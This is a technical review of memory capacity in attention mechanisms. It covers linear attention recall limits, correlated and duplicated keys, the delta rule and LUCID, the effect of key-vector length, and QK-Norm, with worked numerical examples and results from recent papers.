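Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to recall lists of random key-value pairs, varying the number of entries in the memory matrices, S, from 256 to 4,096. The models recalled about S/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and about S/36 with 32,768. Changing the number of parameters or heads while keeping S fixed usually made little difference. Accuracy declined gradually as lists grew longer, so S/32 is the number of pairs recalled from an overfull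 list, not the length of the longest list a model can recall perfectly.

For a single memory matrix with d = 128, and so 16,384 entries, these criteria give very different capacities:

| What counts as recall | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Crosstalk is no longer than the value sought | 128 |
| Average number recalled by trained models, at S/32 | 512 |
| Right answer ranks first for every key | 1,160 |
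| Right answer beats the average of the top 1% of competitors | 2,020 |
| Right answer beats the average of the top 10% of competitors | 4,030 |

(The last three rows apply formulas for very large memories to one of moderate size. The last two allow a vanishing fraction of keys to fail.)

The measured figures are easier to compare with the theory in bits. Half of the 8,192 tokens served as values, so each recalled pair identifies one of 4,096 values, which is 12 bits. At 32 entries per pair, that is 0.38 bits per entry. With the larger vocabulary, each pair carries 14 bits and needs 36 entries, or 0.39 bits per entry. Barnfield and colleagues found a boundary that corresponds to 0.72 bits per entry. The trained models reached roughly half of that limit, though the two criteria differ and trained keys don't have to be random.

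The S/36 rule also held at a larger scale. It predicted that one layer with a state the size of a language model layer's would recall about 3,600 pairs. Plain linear attention recalled 3,018 of 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet, a variant that corrects what the memory already returns for a key before adding to it, recalled 3,442.

Ordinary language-model training didn't bring out this ability. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on rare word pairs that had already occurred in the context. Only 1.7% of tokens completed such a pair. On these tokens, four linear-attention models had a prediction loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention, while on other tokens the difference was at most 0.04 nats. Lindqvist and Orvieto also changed the last fifth of training by repeating sentences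 within the context and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. These changes closed the gap at long distances with a softmax model trained the standard way, but made general language modelling slightly worse. Lack of capacity therefore can't be the only reason that linear attention recalls less.

Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, cites evidence that the learning rate also strongly affects how much recurrent models recall. A low recall score may therefore partly reflect the training settings rather than the memory's capacity.

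### What the exponential figure leaves out

The exponential capacity of softmax attention refers to how many addresses it can distinguish. It doesn't save storage, because a softmax head keeps every key and value. For 4,096 items with d = 128, that is about a million numbers, compared with 16,384 for the linear memory's matrix.

The packing argument also assumes that each key can be chosen freely, but a head has to compute its keys from residual vectors with one learned matrix. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied the effect of this constraint on how many relations a layer can encode. A relation is a rule that one token should attend to another whenever both are in the context. The layer succeeds if every token attends to exactly its related tokens in every possible context. This capacity is a property of the weights, so it differs from the number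 of pairs that a context can hold.

If every token had its own coordinate in the residual stream, the matrix could assign each one a random key, and d would only need to grow as the logarithm of the number of tokens. Real residual vectors have far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so the token vectors already overlap before the head projects them. For m′ relations among m tokens and residual vectors of width $d_{\text{model}}$, Adler proves that the total key dimension, summed over all heads, must be at least of order

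$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\ln\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

The query and key matrices have a limited number of entries, each with limited precision, and together they must specify all the relations. This sets a lower bound on the size of the matrices. If the width of the residual stream is fixed, the key dimension therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the number of relations, rather than with the logarithm of that number. Adler also gives constructions that come within logarithmic factors of this bound.

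This is also a reason to use several heads even when each token needs to find only one other token. The relations that share a head interfere with one another because their token vectors overlap. Splitting the same total key dimension among more heads leaves fewer relations, and so less interference, in each. Splitting helps only if a nonlinearity, such as the softmax, keeps the irrelevant heads from adding their noise to the result. In Adler's experiments with a simplified model, the best number of heads grew in proportion to $m/d_{\text{model}}$. The advantage of several heads remained in a full one-layer transformer that used fixed token vectors from GPT-2.

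Finite precision seems to be a smaller problem for retrieval itself. Zhong and colleagues report that in their experiments, rounding effectively cut off the exponential's power series at around the seventh or eighth order. In principle, that reduces capacity from exponential to polynomial in d. But a memory that compares seventh-order products can still hold on the order of d⁷ items, or over four trillion for d = 64, which is far more than the number of tokens in any context.

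The assumption of randomness is more serious. The results for softmax retrieval, sparse distributed memory and the linear threshold all rely on random vectors, whose overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive. Keys computed from real text aren't independent draws. "Ann" and "Ben" are both names and occur in similar sentences, so their residual vectors have much in common, and their keys will be correlated unless the projection removes what they share.

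## What goes wrong when keys are correlated, and what does not?

Suppose every key in a head is the sum of a distinctive part and one vector that all the keys share. In the text about cars, the shared vector might encode that each item is a person's name. The shared vector makes the keys similar, but it doesn't change which item a softmax head retrieves.

### A component that all keys share

Write each key as $k_j = u_j + c$, where c is the shared vector. The score then splits into two terms:

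$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot u_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q_i\cdot c}{\sqrt d}$$

The term with c depends on the query but not on j, so it moves all of that query's scores by the same amount. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the term cancels.

Suppose the keys for Ann, Ben and Cleo have length 8 and are at right angles to one another. Adding the same vector of length 24, at right angles to all three, to each key increases its length to about 25.3 and raises every pairwise cosine from 0 to 0.9. The weights in the lookup of Ben's car remain 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. High cosines measured between a head's keys in a real model therefore do not prove that the head confuses them.

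The shared vector was harmless here because the keys could grow. If their length is fixed, the shared vector takes up part of it and leaves less for what distinguishes them. Unit keys with a pairwise cosine of ρ can be written as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,w + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_i$$

where w and all the $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. A query equal to its own key has a dot product of 1 with that key and ρ with every other, a difference of 1−ρ. A unit query along $u_i$ alone has dot products of √(1−ρ) and 0. For ρ = 0.9, the differences are 0.1 and 0.32, compared with 1 for keys at right angles. The query that copies its key does worst because 90% of its squared length lies along w, where all the keys are the same.

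With d = 64 and a query and keys of length 8, these differences become score gaps of 0.8, 2.5 and 8. Among eight items, the matching key gets a weight of 0.24 if the query copies it, 0.64 if the query uses only the distinctive part, and 0.998 if the keys are at right angles. Reaching a weight of 0.99 in these three cases would require queries and keys of length 22.9, 12.9 and 7.2.

A transformer can learn the better query, which leaves out the shared part w, because it computes queries and keys with different matrices. Pointing the query slightly away from the competing keys also widens the gap between the target's score and theirs, but with n keys only by a factor of √(n/(n−1)). In a Hopfield network, the query is usually a damaged copy of a stored pattern, so it contains the shared part too.

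Linear attention has no softmax to cancel the shared vector. Its output is

$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j = \sum_j (q\cdot u_j)\,v_j \;+\; (q\cdot c)\sum_j v_j$$

so a shared vector adds the sum of all stored values, multiplied by q·c. This term vanishes only if the query is at right angles to c or the values sum to zero. Take 100 unit keys with pairwise cosines of 0.9 and random values of length 1. A query equal to its key returns the right value plus 0.9 times each of the other 99, and the crosstalk is about nine times as long as the value sought. For 100 random keys with d = 128, it would be slightly shorter than the value.

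### Clusters and duplicates

A vector that only some of the keys share doesn't cancel in the softmax. It shifts the scores of all the keys in that cluster by the same amount relative to the other keys, which can help a head find the cluster. To tell the keys within the cluster apart, the head still has to use the parts that differ between them.

If g items have the same key, every query gives them the same score, so none can receive a weight above 1/g at any temperature. Suppose the text mentions two people called Ben, one with a green car and one with a red car, and the keys encode only the name. At best, the head can return (5, 5), halfway between green and red. But if the text just repeats that Ben's car is green, the copies share the weight and the output is still green.

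Nearly identical keys have a small gap, which a low enough temperature can widen. At higher temperatures, the output is close to the cluster's average. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that their Hopfield network has stable states near such averages, which they call metastable. If several patterns resemble one another and are well separated from the rest, even a query equal to one of them can settle near their average. If no pattern is well separated, every query ends up near the average of all the patterns.

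Duplicates of a wrong key also draw attention away from the right one. A wrong key that occurs m times adds m equal terms to the softmax's denominator, so the right key's score needs an extra lead of ln m, or about 2.1 for eight copies. Subtracting ln m from each copy's score, known as count correction, removes that advantage exactly, but clusters in real text contain similar keys rather than exact copies.

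Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, worked out what count correction achieves in that case. The model has one target and M clusters of m competitors each. Each competitor's score has mean 0 and variance d, and is the sum of a random part shared across its cluster and a random part of its own. Two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ. Both M and m grow exponentially with d, with $M = e^{\alpha_1 d}$. The target's score is s·d, and Park asks how large s must be for the target's weight to approach 1.

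Correlation and duplication have opposite effects. If the number of competitors is fixed, raising their correlation ρ lowers the expected logarithm of their total weight, because correlated scores rise and fall together, leaving fewer independent chances for one to be very high. Adding copies of a competitor always increases the total weight.

With count correction, the target needs

$$s > \sqrt{2\alpha_1}$$

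which is what it would need against M independent competitors. Choosing the best temperature after seeing all the scores doesn't lower this threshold. Cooling helps at first, because it reduces the combined weight of the many ordinary competitors, but past a certain point it mainly boosts the few with exceptionally high scores. Dividing a cluster's weight by its size leaves those exceptional members in place.

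Averaging the scores within each cluster before the softmax removes them. The items' individual parts cancel in the average and only the common part remains, so the threshold falls to

$$s > \sqrt{2\rho\alpha_1}$$

The improvement is large when clusters are loose. A correlation of 0.25 halves the threshold, but a correlation of 0.9 lowers it by only 5%. The theorem also requires someone to supply the clusters, and the target must be alone in its cluster. Park, the sole author, used AI tools for the proofs and code, so an independent check would be useful.

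Park also tried both corrections on sentence vectors from a pretrained encoder. The data were customers' questions to a bank, labelled with 77 intents such as reporting a lost card. The keys came from one set of questions and the queries from another, and any key with the query's intent counted as relevant. In the crowded contexts, 38 of the wrong intents had eight keys each. The table gives the average total weight on the relevant keys, with a temperature chosen separately for each method on validation data.

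| Keys in the context | Ordinary softmax | Count correction | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per intent | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Eight exact copies for some wrong intents | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Eight different sentences for some wrong intents | 0.234 | 0.342 | 0.440 |
| Four different sentences for the right intent | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| Three wrong sentences placed in the target's group | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.005 |

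Count correction and averaging both undid the damage from exact copies. Averaging did better than count correction with eight different sentences, as the theory suggests. But count correction reached 0.511 when Park used the answer to pick the best temperature for each query, so this experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's claim about all temperatures. Averaging failed almost completely when the target's group contained wrong sentences, because it averaged their low scores and wrong values with the target's.

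### What correlation costs a linear memory

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, measured crosstalk in Kohonen's memory. TANSAR is a system that stores edited facts in such a memory and feeds them into a language model. They used artificial 1,024-dimensional keys so that they could control the correlation. Their "isotropic" keys pointed in random directions. Their "semantic" keys combined a direction common to all keys (4% of the squared length), one of 64 topic directions (30%), and a random remainder.

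They also tested centring, which subtracts the mean key from each key and then rescales the results to length 1. In the example with ρ = 0.9, this would remove w and leave the keys almost exactly at right angles. Subtraction alone doesn't change a softmax head's output, because a shared vector cancels anyway. Any benefit to such a head comes from the rescaling, which lengthens the distinctive part of each key.

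For random values of length 1, the crosstalk's mean squared length is the number of other items times the mean squared cosine between keys. Abdulla and colleagues calculated how many items the memory can hold before the typical crosstalk exceeds half the length of the value sought:

| Keys | Capacity | Mean squared crosstalk with 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 257 | 4.0 |
| Semantic | 58 | 17.3 |
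| Semantic, then centred | 101 | 10.2 |

The semantic keys had an average cosine of only 0.047, yet they reduced the capacity by more than three quarters. Squaring the overlaps makes the few large ones count most, and these are between keys on the same topic. Centring recovered only about a fifth of the lost capacity because it can't remove the topic directions.

The outputs nevertheless remained recognisable. With 4,096 semantic keys, the crosstalk was about four times as long as the correct value, but that value was still the stored one closest to the output in 99.5% of cases. Deleting facts was also fairly safe. To delete a fact, TANSAR subtracts its key-value product from the matrix, which changes every other key's output in proportion to that key's cosine with the deleted key. The most similar key's output changed by an average of 16.1% with semantic keys and 7.6% with isotropic ones,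 and no deletion changed which stored value was closest.

More memory doesn't always help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, studied a linear memory that first passes each key through a random nonlinear map with R output coordinates. The dot product of two mapped keys approximates a similarity K, which is 1 for identical keys and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the values are random, the cosine $C_i$ between the value recalled for item i and the right one roughly satisfies

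$$\frac{1}{C_i^{2}} \;\approx\; 1 + \sum_{j\neq i} K_{ij}^{2} + \frac{n-1}{R}$$

Increasing R shrinks the last term, but the sum depends only on how similar the keys are, so it sets an upper limit that adding coordinates cannot raise.

Zhang and colleagues calculated this ceiling for 4,096 images, using vectors from an image-recognition network as keys. It was 0.652 for the original keys and 0.979 after centring and rescaling. Whitening, which also gives every direction the same variance, raised it to 0.996, even though it cut the keys from 2,048 coordinates to 256. K depends only on the distances between keys, and centring doesn't change those distances because it subtracts the same vector from every key. The increase from 0.652 to 0.979 must therefore have come from rescaling.

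A sharper K also works. When K fell off about twice as fast in the exponent, much like halving a temperature, the uncentred keys had a ceiling of about 0.997. With a K about half as sharp, some whitened keys had a ceiling of only 0.20. The correlation of the keys is therefore of little use without knowing how sharp K is. Zhang and colleagues tested only queries identical to stored keys, and a sharper K makes a memory less tolerant of inexact queries.

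They also tested the effect of clustering with the number of items fixed at 120. They filled one memory with brain or pelvis scans from 120 patients, one image each, and another with five neighbouring images from each of 24 patients. The clustered memory had a lower average ceiling in all eight combinations of body part, scan type and image encoder.

### Erase, then write

Centring changes the keys, while the delta rule changes how a linear memory stores them. DeltaNet, which recalled more pairs than plain linear attention in Lindqvist and Orvieto's test, uses this rule. To store a value v under a unit key k in a memory matrix S, it reads what the memory already returns for that key, Sk, subtracts this from the new value, and stores only the difference:

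$$S_{\text{new}} = S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the error the step corrects. With β = 1, the update is the same as erasing the old answer and writing the new one:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S - (Sk)\,k^{\top} + v\,k^{\top}$$

Suppose Ben repaints his green car blue, and both colors are stored under the same key. Kohonen's sum then returns green plus blue, while the delta rule returns blue because it adds only the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns. If the memory already returns the right value, that difference is zero, so repeating a fact doesn't strengthen it.

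The rule is less kind to keys that are merely similar. Store a under $k_1$ and then b under $k_2$, where the two unit keys have a cosine of 0.9. Before the second write, the memory returns 0.9a for $k_2$, so it stores b − 0.9a there. A query equal to $k_2$ now returns exactly b. But a query equal to $k_1$ returns

$$a + 0.9\,(b - 0.9a) = 0.19a + 0.9b$$

which is mostly the wrong value. Kohonen's sum would have returned a + 0.9b. The delta rule gets the newest item right at the expense of similar older ones. The older value isn't gone, because a query at right angles to $k_2$ would still return a multiple of a alone, but the head would have to learn to produce that query.

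Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested how much an erasing term helps small trained models. They trained a one-layer recurrent network with a memory of 1,024 numbers to recall 32 key-value pairs. Accuracy was 65.3% with the term and 39.0% without it. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, raised accuracy to 99.2% and 95.8%. At a better learning rate, both were close to 100%. The erasing term therefore helped mainly when the network lacked the convolution. These results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed. The networks also learned their own keys, so the experiment did not control how correlated the keys were.

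### Applying the delta rule to softmax attention

*LUCID* (Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the delta rule to softmax attention. Apart from the normalization that makes the weights sum to 1, softmax attention is a linear memory whose keys have many more dimensions. The dot product of two of these expanded keys is exp(k·k′), where k and k′ are the original keys. This is always positive, so the expanded keys are never exactly orthogonal. LUCID applies the delta rule to them without computing them explicitly.

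It first rescales copies of the keys to length √d and compares each with every earlier one:

$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}-\sqrt d\right) = e^{-\sqrt d\,(1-\cos\theta_{ij})}, \qquad j \le i$$

This matrix of key-key similarities is LUCID's preconditioner. Its diagonal entries are 1. With d = 64, an entry is 0.45 for a cosine of 0.9, 0.018 for a cosine of 0.5, and 0.0003 for keys at right angles, so similar pairs dominate it. LUCID then replaces each value with a corrected one, working from the start of the text:

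$$y_i = v_i - \sum_{j<i} P_{ij}\,y_j$$

Finally, it computes the usual softmax weights from the original queries and keys and uses them to blend the corrected values.

If two keys of length 8 have a cosine of 0.9 and values a and b, in that order, a query equal to the later key gives that key a weight of 0.69 and the earlier key 0.31. Standard attention therefore returns 0.69b + 0.31a. LUCID corrects the later key's value to b − 0.45a, so it returns 0.69(b − 0.45a) + 0.31a. The a terms cancel, leaving 0.69b. For a query equal to the earlier key, LUCID returns 0.55a + 0.31b, while standard attention returns 0.69a + 0.31b. LUCID favours recent items, as the delta rule does, because its correction removes only the overlap with earlier keys.

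A lower temperature would also separate the two keys, but Duvvuri and colleagues object that the gradient vanishes as the softmax sharpens. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1−a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and 0.0099 when a is 0.99. LUCID can keep the weights softer because its corrected values provide part of the separation.

The LUCID paper proves that LUCID's gradient isn't zero, but the proof assumes that the attention weights are not concentrated on one position. Standard attention also has a nonzero gradient under those conditions, so the theorem doesn't show an advantage for LUCID. Better evidence for LUCID comes from an experiment in which a one-layer model first learned to copy ten digits and then, without a reset, had to output running averages. With standard attention, the off-diagonal derivatives shrank about a thousandfold during the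 copying phase, and the model then had difficulty learning the averages. With LUCID, the derivatives stayed larger and the model learned the new task within a few thousand steps.

Duvvuri and colleagues also trained language models of about a billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then briefly on texts of 65,536 tokens. They tested whether the models could find one or several planted facts in a long text. LUCID takes up to 5.5% longer to train, so they gave one standard model 10% more training steps in the long-text phase. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

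| Task | Text length in tokens | Standard | Standard, 10% more steps | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 4,096 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 68.6 |
| One fact | 8,192 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 50.2 |
| One fact | 16,384 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| Several facts | 8,192 | 23.2 | 23.4 | 33.2 |
| Several facts | 16,384 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Several facts | 32,768 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The extra training made almost no difference, which suggests that LUCID's advantage doesn't come from computation alone. Duvvuri and colleagues report an advantage of about 20% over the longer-trained model for retrieving several facts, but these results show a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points for several facts and larger differences for single facts. At 65,536 tokens, both designs scored 2% on both tasks.

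The LUCID paper also reports gains of up to 18% on BABILong, a test that hides simple reasoning problems in long texts. The most stable of those results came from a model that combined LUCID with a different position encoding. That encoding held up better than standard attention even without LUCID, so it probably accounts for part of the gain. The models were also weak at retrieval to begin with, and a stronger model may have less crosstalk for LUCID to remove.

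### When similar keys help

When a text says that Ben's automobile is green and the question is about Ben's car, the lookup works only if the key for "automobile" is close to a query about cars. Abdulla and colleagues attribute both a memory's ability to handle paraphrases and its crosstalk to correlation between keys. Assigning every sentence a random key would remove most of the crosstalk, but a query made from a paraphrase would then match no key.

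Several similar keys can also increase the total weight on the right memory. In Park's experiment with bank customers' questions, the right intent received a total weight of 0.614 under the ordinary softmax when it had four keys, but only 0.234 when it had one key and 38 of the wrong intents had eight each. The four keys came from different sentences, so a query was more likely to match one of them closely. Averaging their scores removed that advantage and reduced the weight from 0.614 to 0.465.

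Many tasks require combining several items rather than retrieving one. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of a transformer mostly average over all positions, while heads in higher layers tend to average over a subset, as in a metastable state. When the items are noisy measurements of the same quantity, as in Demir and Doğan's analysis, their average is more accurate than any single item.

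The harm from overlapping keys also depends on the values. If similar keys have similar values, the crosstalk resembles the right answer. Zhang and colleagues saw this in memories whose keys and values both came from real images. Their formula for random values differed from the measured cosines by 0.113 on average, while a version that accounted for similarities between values differed by 0.004.

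How correlated the keys should be therefore depends on what the head has to return. A head that returns the colour of Ben's car needs keys for Ann and Ben that are far apart along some direction its query can use, but the two keys can be identical if the head only has to detect whether the passage is about cars.

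## What does the length of a key vector do?

Most of the examples so far used keys of equal length, so the keys differed only in direction. Standard transformers don't enforce equal lengths, and *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2026) reports that key lengths vary considerably in practice.

### The query's length and the key's length

Attention scores form a grid with one row per query and one column per key. A query's length multiplies every score in its row, while a key's length multiplies every score in its column (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*).

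The length of each position's query works like an inverse temperature for that position. In the lookup of Ben's car, halving the query's length lowers the matching score from 4 to 2 and the weight on Ben from 0.965 to 0.79, but Ben's key still scores highest.

Lengthening a key raises its positive scores and lowers its negative ones. Suppose a key scores 1 against one query, 0 against a second and −1 against a third. If its length doubles, the scores become 2, 0 and −2. The item gains weight in the first lookup, keeps the same weight in the second and loses weight in the third.

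These gains and losses don't balance out. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) describes the key's length as controlling how much "general" attention an item draws, and a short calculation shows why. If a query's coordinates are random with mean 0 and variance 1, a key of length ℓ gets a score with mean 0 and variance ℓ²/d. The exponential of that score, which is the numerator of the attention weight, averages about $e^{\ell^2/2d}$, or 1.6 for a key of length √d and 7.4 for a key twice as long. The longer key attracts far more attention overall, although it scores below zero for half of all queries.

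### When a longer key beats the exact match

Suppose a query of length 1 has the same direction as a key of length 1, and another key has length 3 and lies at 60 degrees to the query. Without the division by √d, the exact match scores 1 and the longer key scores 3 × cos 60° = 1.5, so the longer key gets more weight. Lowering the temperature would only give the wrong key more weight, because it doesn't change the ranking.

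In general, if the query points at the matching key $k_*$, a competitor at angle θ to it wins when

$$\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta > \lVert k_*\rVert, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\lVert k_j\rVert}{\lVert k_*\rVert} > \frac{1}{\cos\theta}$$

If all keys have the same length, the ratio on the left is 1. The right side is always above 1 for a key that points in a different direction, so the error can't happen. If lengths differ, how much longer the other key must be to cause the error depends on the cosine between the two keys. At a cosine of 0.9, it needs to be only 11% longer. At 0.36, it would have to be 2.8 times as long, and that is about the largest cosine to expect between a key and 4,095 random keys with d = 128.

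Ram and Gray (2012), in *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures*, observe that under most similarity measures nothing is more similar to an item than the item itself, but that this isn't true of the dot product. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, and its dot product with a longer vector nearby can easily be larger.

A transformer can often avoid the error, because a query doesn't have to point at its key. If the exact match is at (1, 0) and the long key is at (1.5, 2.6), the query (1, −0.6), which leans away from the long key, gives the exact match the higher score, 1 compared with about −0.06.

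But some keys can't be the best match for any query. Three keys of length 3, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, form a triangle that contains every key in the plane shorter than 1.5. Any key inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Keys of equal length lie on a sphere, where no point is a weighted average of the others, so each distinct key is the best match for some query. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020) cites a related finding that the output layer of language models is systematically less likely to predict words with shorter vectors.

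### Matching by distance

Choosing the key nearest to the query, instead of the one with the largest dot product, restores the missing property. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k_j\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k_j$$

The first term is the same for every key. The nearest key is therefore the one with the highest value of

$$q\cdot k_j - \tfrac12\lVert k_j\rVert^2$$

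In the 60-degree example, the exact match now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the long key scores 1.5 − 4.5 = −3. A key equal to the query always scores highest under this rule, because its distance from the query is zero.

An attention head could make this correction with one extra coordinate. If each key becomes $(k_j,\,-\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2)$ and each query becomes $(q, 1)$, their dot product is the corrected score. The key matrix can't compute the new coordinate because squaring isn't linear, so an earlier layer would have to supply it. Hand-built heads use the same construction to find an item by its number.

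With the correction, the query's length can also change which key wins. If the query in the example keeps its direction but grows beyond length 8, the long key wins again, because the dot products grow while the penalty stays the same. To prevent this, the query's extra coordinate has to grow along with the rest.

In *Universal Hopfield Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) compared similarity measures in associative memories and found that distances gave more robust retrieval and higher capacity than dot products on many tasks. They considered both Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences between coordinates. In their framework, the ideal query is a damaged copy of a stored item. A transformer's query needn't be similar in length to its key, so the advantage of distances may not carry over.

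A different extra coordinate makes all keys equally long without changing any score. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) appends $\sqrt{M^2-\lVert k_j\rVert^2}$ to each stored vector and 0 to the query, where M is at least the length of the longest stored vector. Software that searches by distance can then find the largest dot product. But with M = 3, the squared distances in the 60-degree example are 8 for the exact match and 7 for the long key, so the long key is still nearer to the query. Equal lengths don't help here because the exact match's new coordinate is nonzero and the query's is 0, so the two no longer point in the same direction.

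This construction matters for systems that speed up attention by searching the stored keys instead of scoring every one. Some of these systems normalise the keys and then search by cosine similarity. Dehghankar and Asudeh object that this alters the scores the model was trained to use.

### Length as a prior

Whether the long key's advantage is an error depends on the task. Rearranging the distance formula gives, again without the division by √d,

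$$e^{q\cdot k_j} = e^{\lVert q\rVert^2/2}\; e^{\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2}\; e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2}$$

The first factor is the same for all keys and cancels in the softmax. The last measures how close the key is to the query. The middle factor depends only on the key, so it acts as a prior, a preference for some items before the query is considered. So standard attention is equivalent to matching by distance with a prior that favours long keys. In the 60-degree example, the prior favours the long key by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, while closeness favours the exact match by only e³·⁵, or about 33.

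Such a prior helps when the query is vague and some items are needed more often than others. In a story mostly about Ben, for example, a query for "he" should favor Ben. The same prior hurts retrieval when the query is precise and the item it matches is rarely needed.

A head can also build a prior over keys from a vector that all its queries share. If each query is $q_i = u_i + b$, its score with key j contains the term $b\cdot k_j$, which is the same for every query but differs between keys. Lengthening a key in the direction of b raises its score in every lookup. A vector shared by all the keys would not have this effect, because it would add the same amount to all of a query's scores and cancel in the softmax.

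Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models use key length in this token-specific way. They ran a standard 190-million-parameter model on 128 passages of web text and, at each position, swapped key lengths between passages without changing the keys' directions. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 nats, compared with only 0.017 when they swapped query lengths instead. Because the swaps stayed within a position, they preserved any differences in length that depend on position alone, so the increase must come from differences between tokens or contexts. The model had learned to rely on those differences, though a model trained without them might have found a substitute.

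### When length rewards the wrong cue

Govindarajan and colleagues designed a small task in which key lengths can cause a model to make errors. Each input is a sequence of vectors, each made up of ten random numbers followed by a label from one of ten classes. One vector's random numbers come from a different distribution, and the model has to find that odd vector and report its label. The odd vector's ten numbers have an expected squared length of 100, compared with 10 for the others, so it is typically about three times as long.

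In about half of the training examples, the odd vector is close to one fixed vector, which creates a shortcut. A model that only learns to look for this fixed vector can answer those examples but fails on the rest. The odd vector also tends to be near the tenth position, which creates a second, weaker shortcut.

QUEST rescales every key to length 1 but leaves the queries alone, while QK-Norm rescales both queries and keys to a fixed length. QUEST's developers compared the two methods by training transformers with one layer and one head, using 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and repeating the runs with different data and starting weights. A run counted as a success if accuracy exceeded 90% on both the training and test sets. QUEST succeeded in 58% of runs and QK-Norm in about 0%. Many of the QK-Norm models did no better than chance even on the training data.

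Standard attention often failed by learning the shortcut. In those runs, the odd vector's key grew longer during training in examples with the shortcut, but it was about as long as the other keys in examples without it. The head had learned to give long keys to the misleading cue. The same thing happened when only the queries were rescaled.

This growth can reinforce itself. The derivative of q·k with respect to either vector is the other vector, so if more attention to an item reduces the loss, a long key produces a large update to the query, and a long query produces a large update to the key. Items with little attention contribute little to the updates, so the head has less chance to learn the reliable cue. Fixing the length of either vector weakens this feedback, but fixing only the query's length still lets individual keys grow.

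Govindarajan and colleagues say QK-Norm fails because it discards the lengths that reveal the odd vector. That can't be the whole explanation, because QUEST discards the lengths of its keys too. The model reads its answer from an extra summary token, which is the same for every input, so the length of that token's query is one learned number. One QK-Norm variant they tested also multiplies all of a head's scores by a learned number. In this task, QUEST and that variant can produce exactly the same attention weights, so the difference in their results must come from how they train.

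QUEST probably succeeds because a key's direction after rescaling can still depend on the input's length. Suppose a key consists of a constant coordinate of 3.2 and the ten random numbers. Rescaling the key to length 1 changes the constant coordinate to 0.71 if the random numbers have length 3.2, and to 0.30 if they have length 10. A query that scores this coordinate negatively will therefore give a higher score to the key that was longer before rescaling. The learned position vectors could supply such a constant.

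### QK-Norm

QK-Norm has become common because it stops the growth of queries and keys from driving up the scores, and very large scores can make training unstable. Tao and colleagues list the open language models OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among those that use it.

Henry and colleagues introduced the method for machine translation. They rescaled each head's queries and keys to length 1, which turns every dot product into a cosine. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for the softmax. Even if all competitors were at right angles to the query, the matching key would receive a weight of only 0.0007 among 4,096 keys. They therefore multiplied the cosines by a learned number g, which started at

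$$g_0 = \log_2(L^2 - L)$$

where L is the length of nearly the longest sentences in the training data (the 97.5th percentile). For L = 75, this is about 12.4. With 75 keys at right angles to one another, a weight of 0.99 requires a gap of 8.9, so the starting value leaves some room to spare. Average translation quality across five language pairs rose by 0.928 points on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. But the comparison also replaced a different normalisation layer elsewhere in the network, so QK-Norm may not deserve all the credit.

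Current versions usually rescale to length √d and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain γ. In the notation of *DNT* (2025), adapted to a single key, this is

$$\hat k = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt d\; k}{\lVert k\rVert}$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Queries get the same treatment with their own gain. According to *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), common implementations compute the length separately for each token and head, but share the gain across heads.

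If the gains are all 1, the query and key both have length √d, and dividing their dot product by √d gives a score of √d·cos θ, which cannot exceed √d. *nGPT* (2024), a transformer that also normalises its weight matrices, starts training with the same limit. It rescales queries and keys to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by √d so that the scores of random pairs have a variance of 1.

The formula for random keys shows how restrictive this cap is. With a matching score of √d, the weight on the match is roughly

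$$a_* \approx \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\sqrt d+1/2}}$$

| Head dimension | Highest possible score | Weight on the match among 4,096 random keys | Gain on both query and key needed for a weight of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

(The last column assumes the same gain for every coordinate.)

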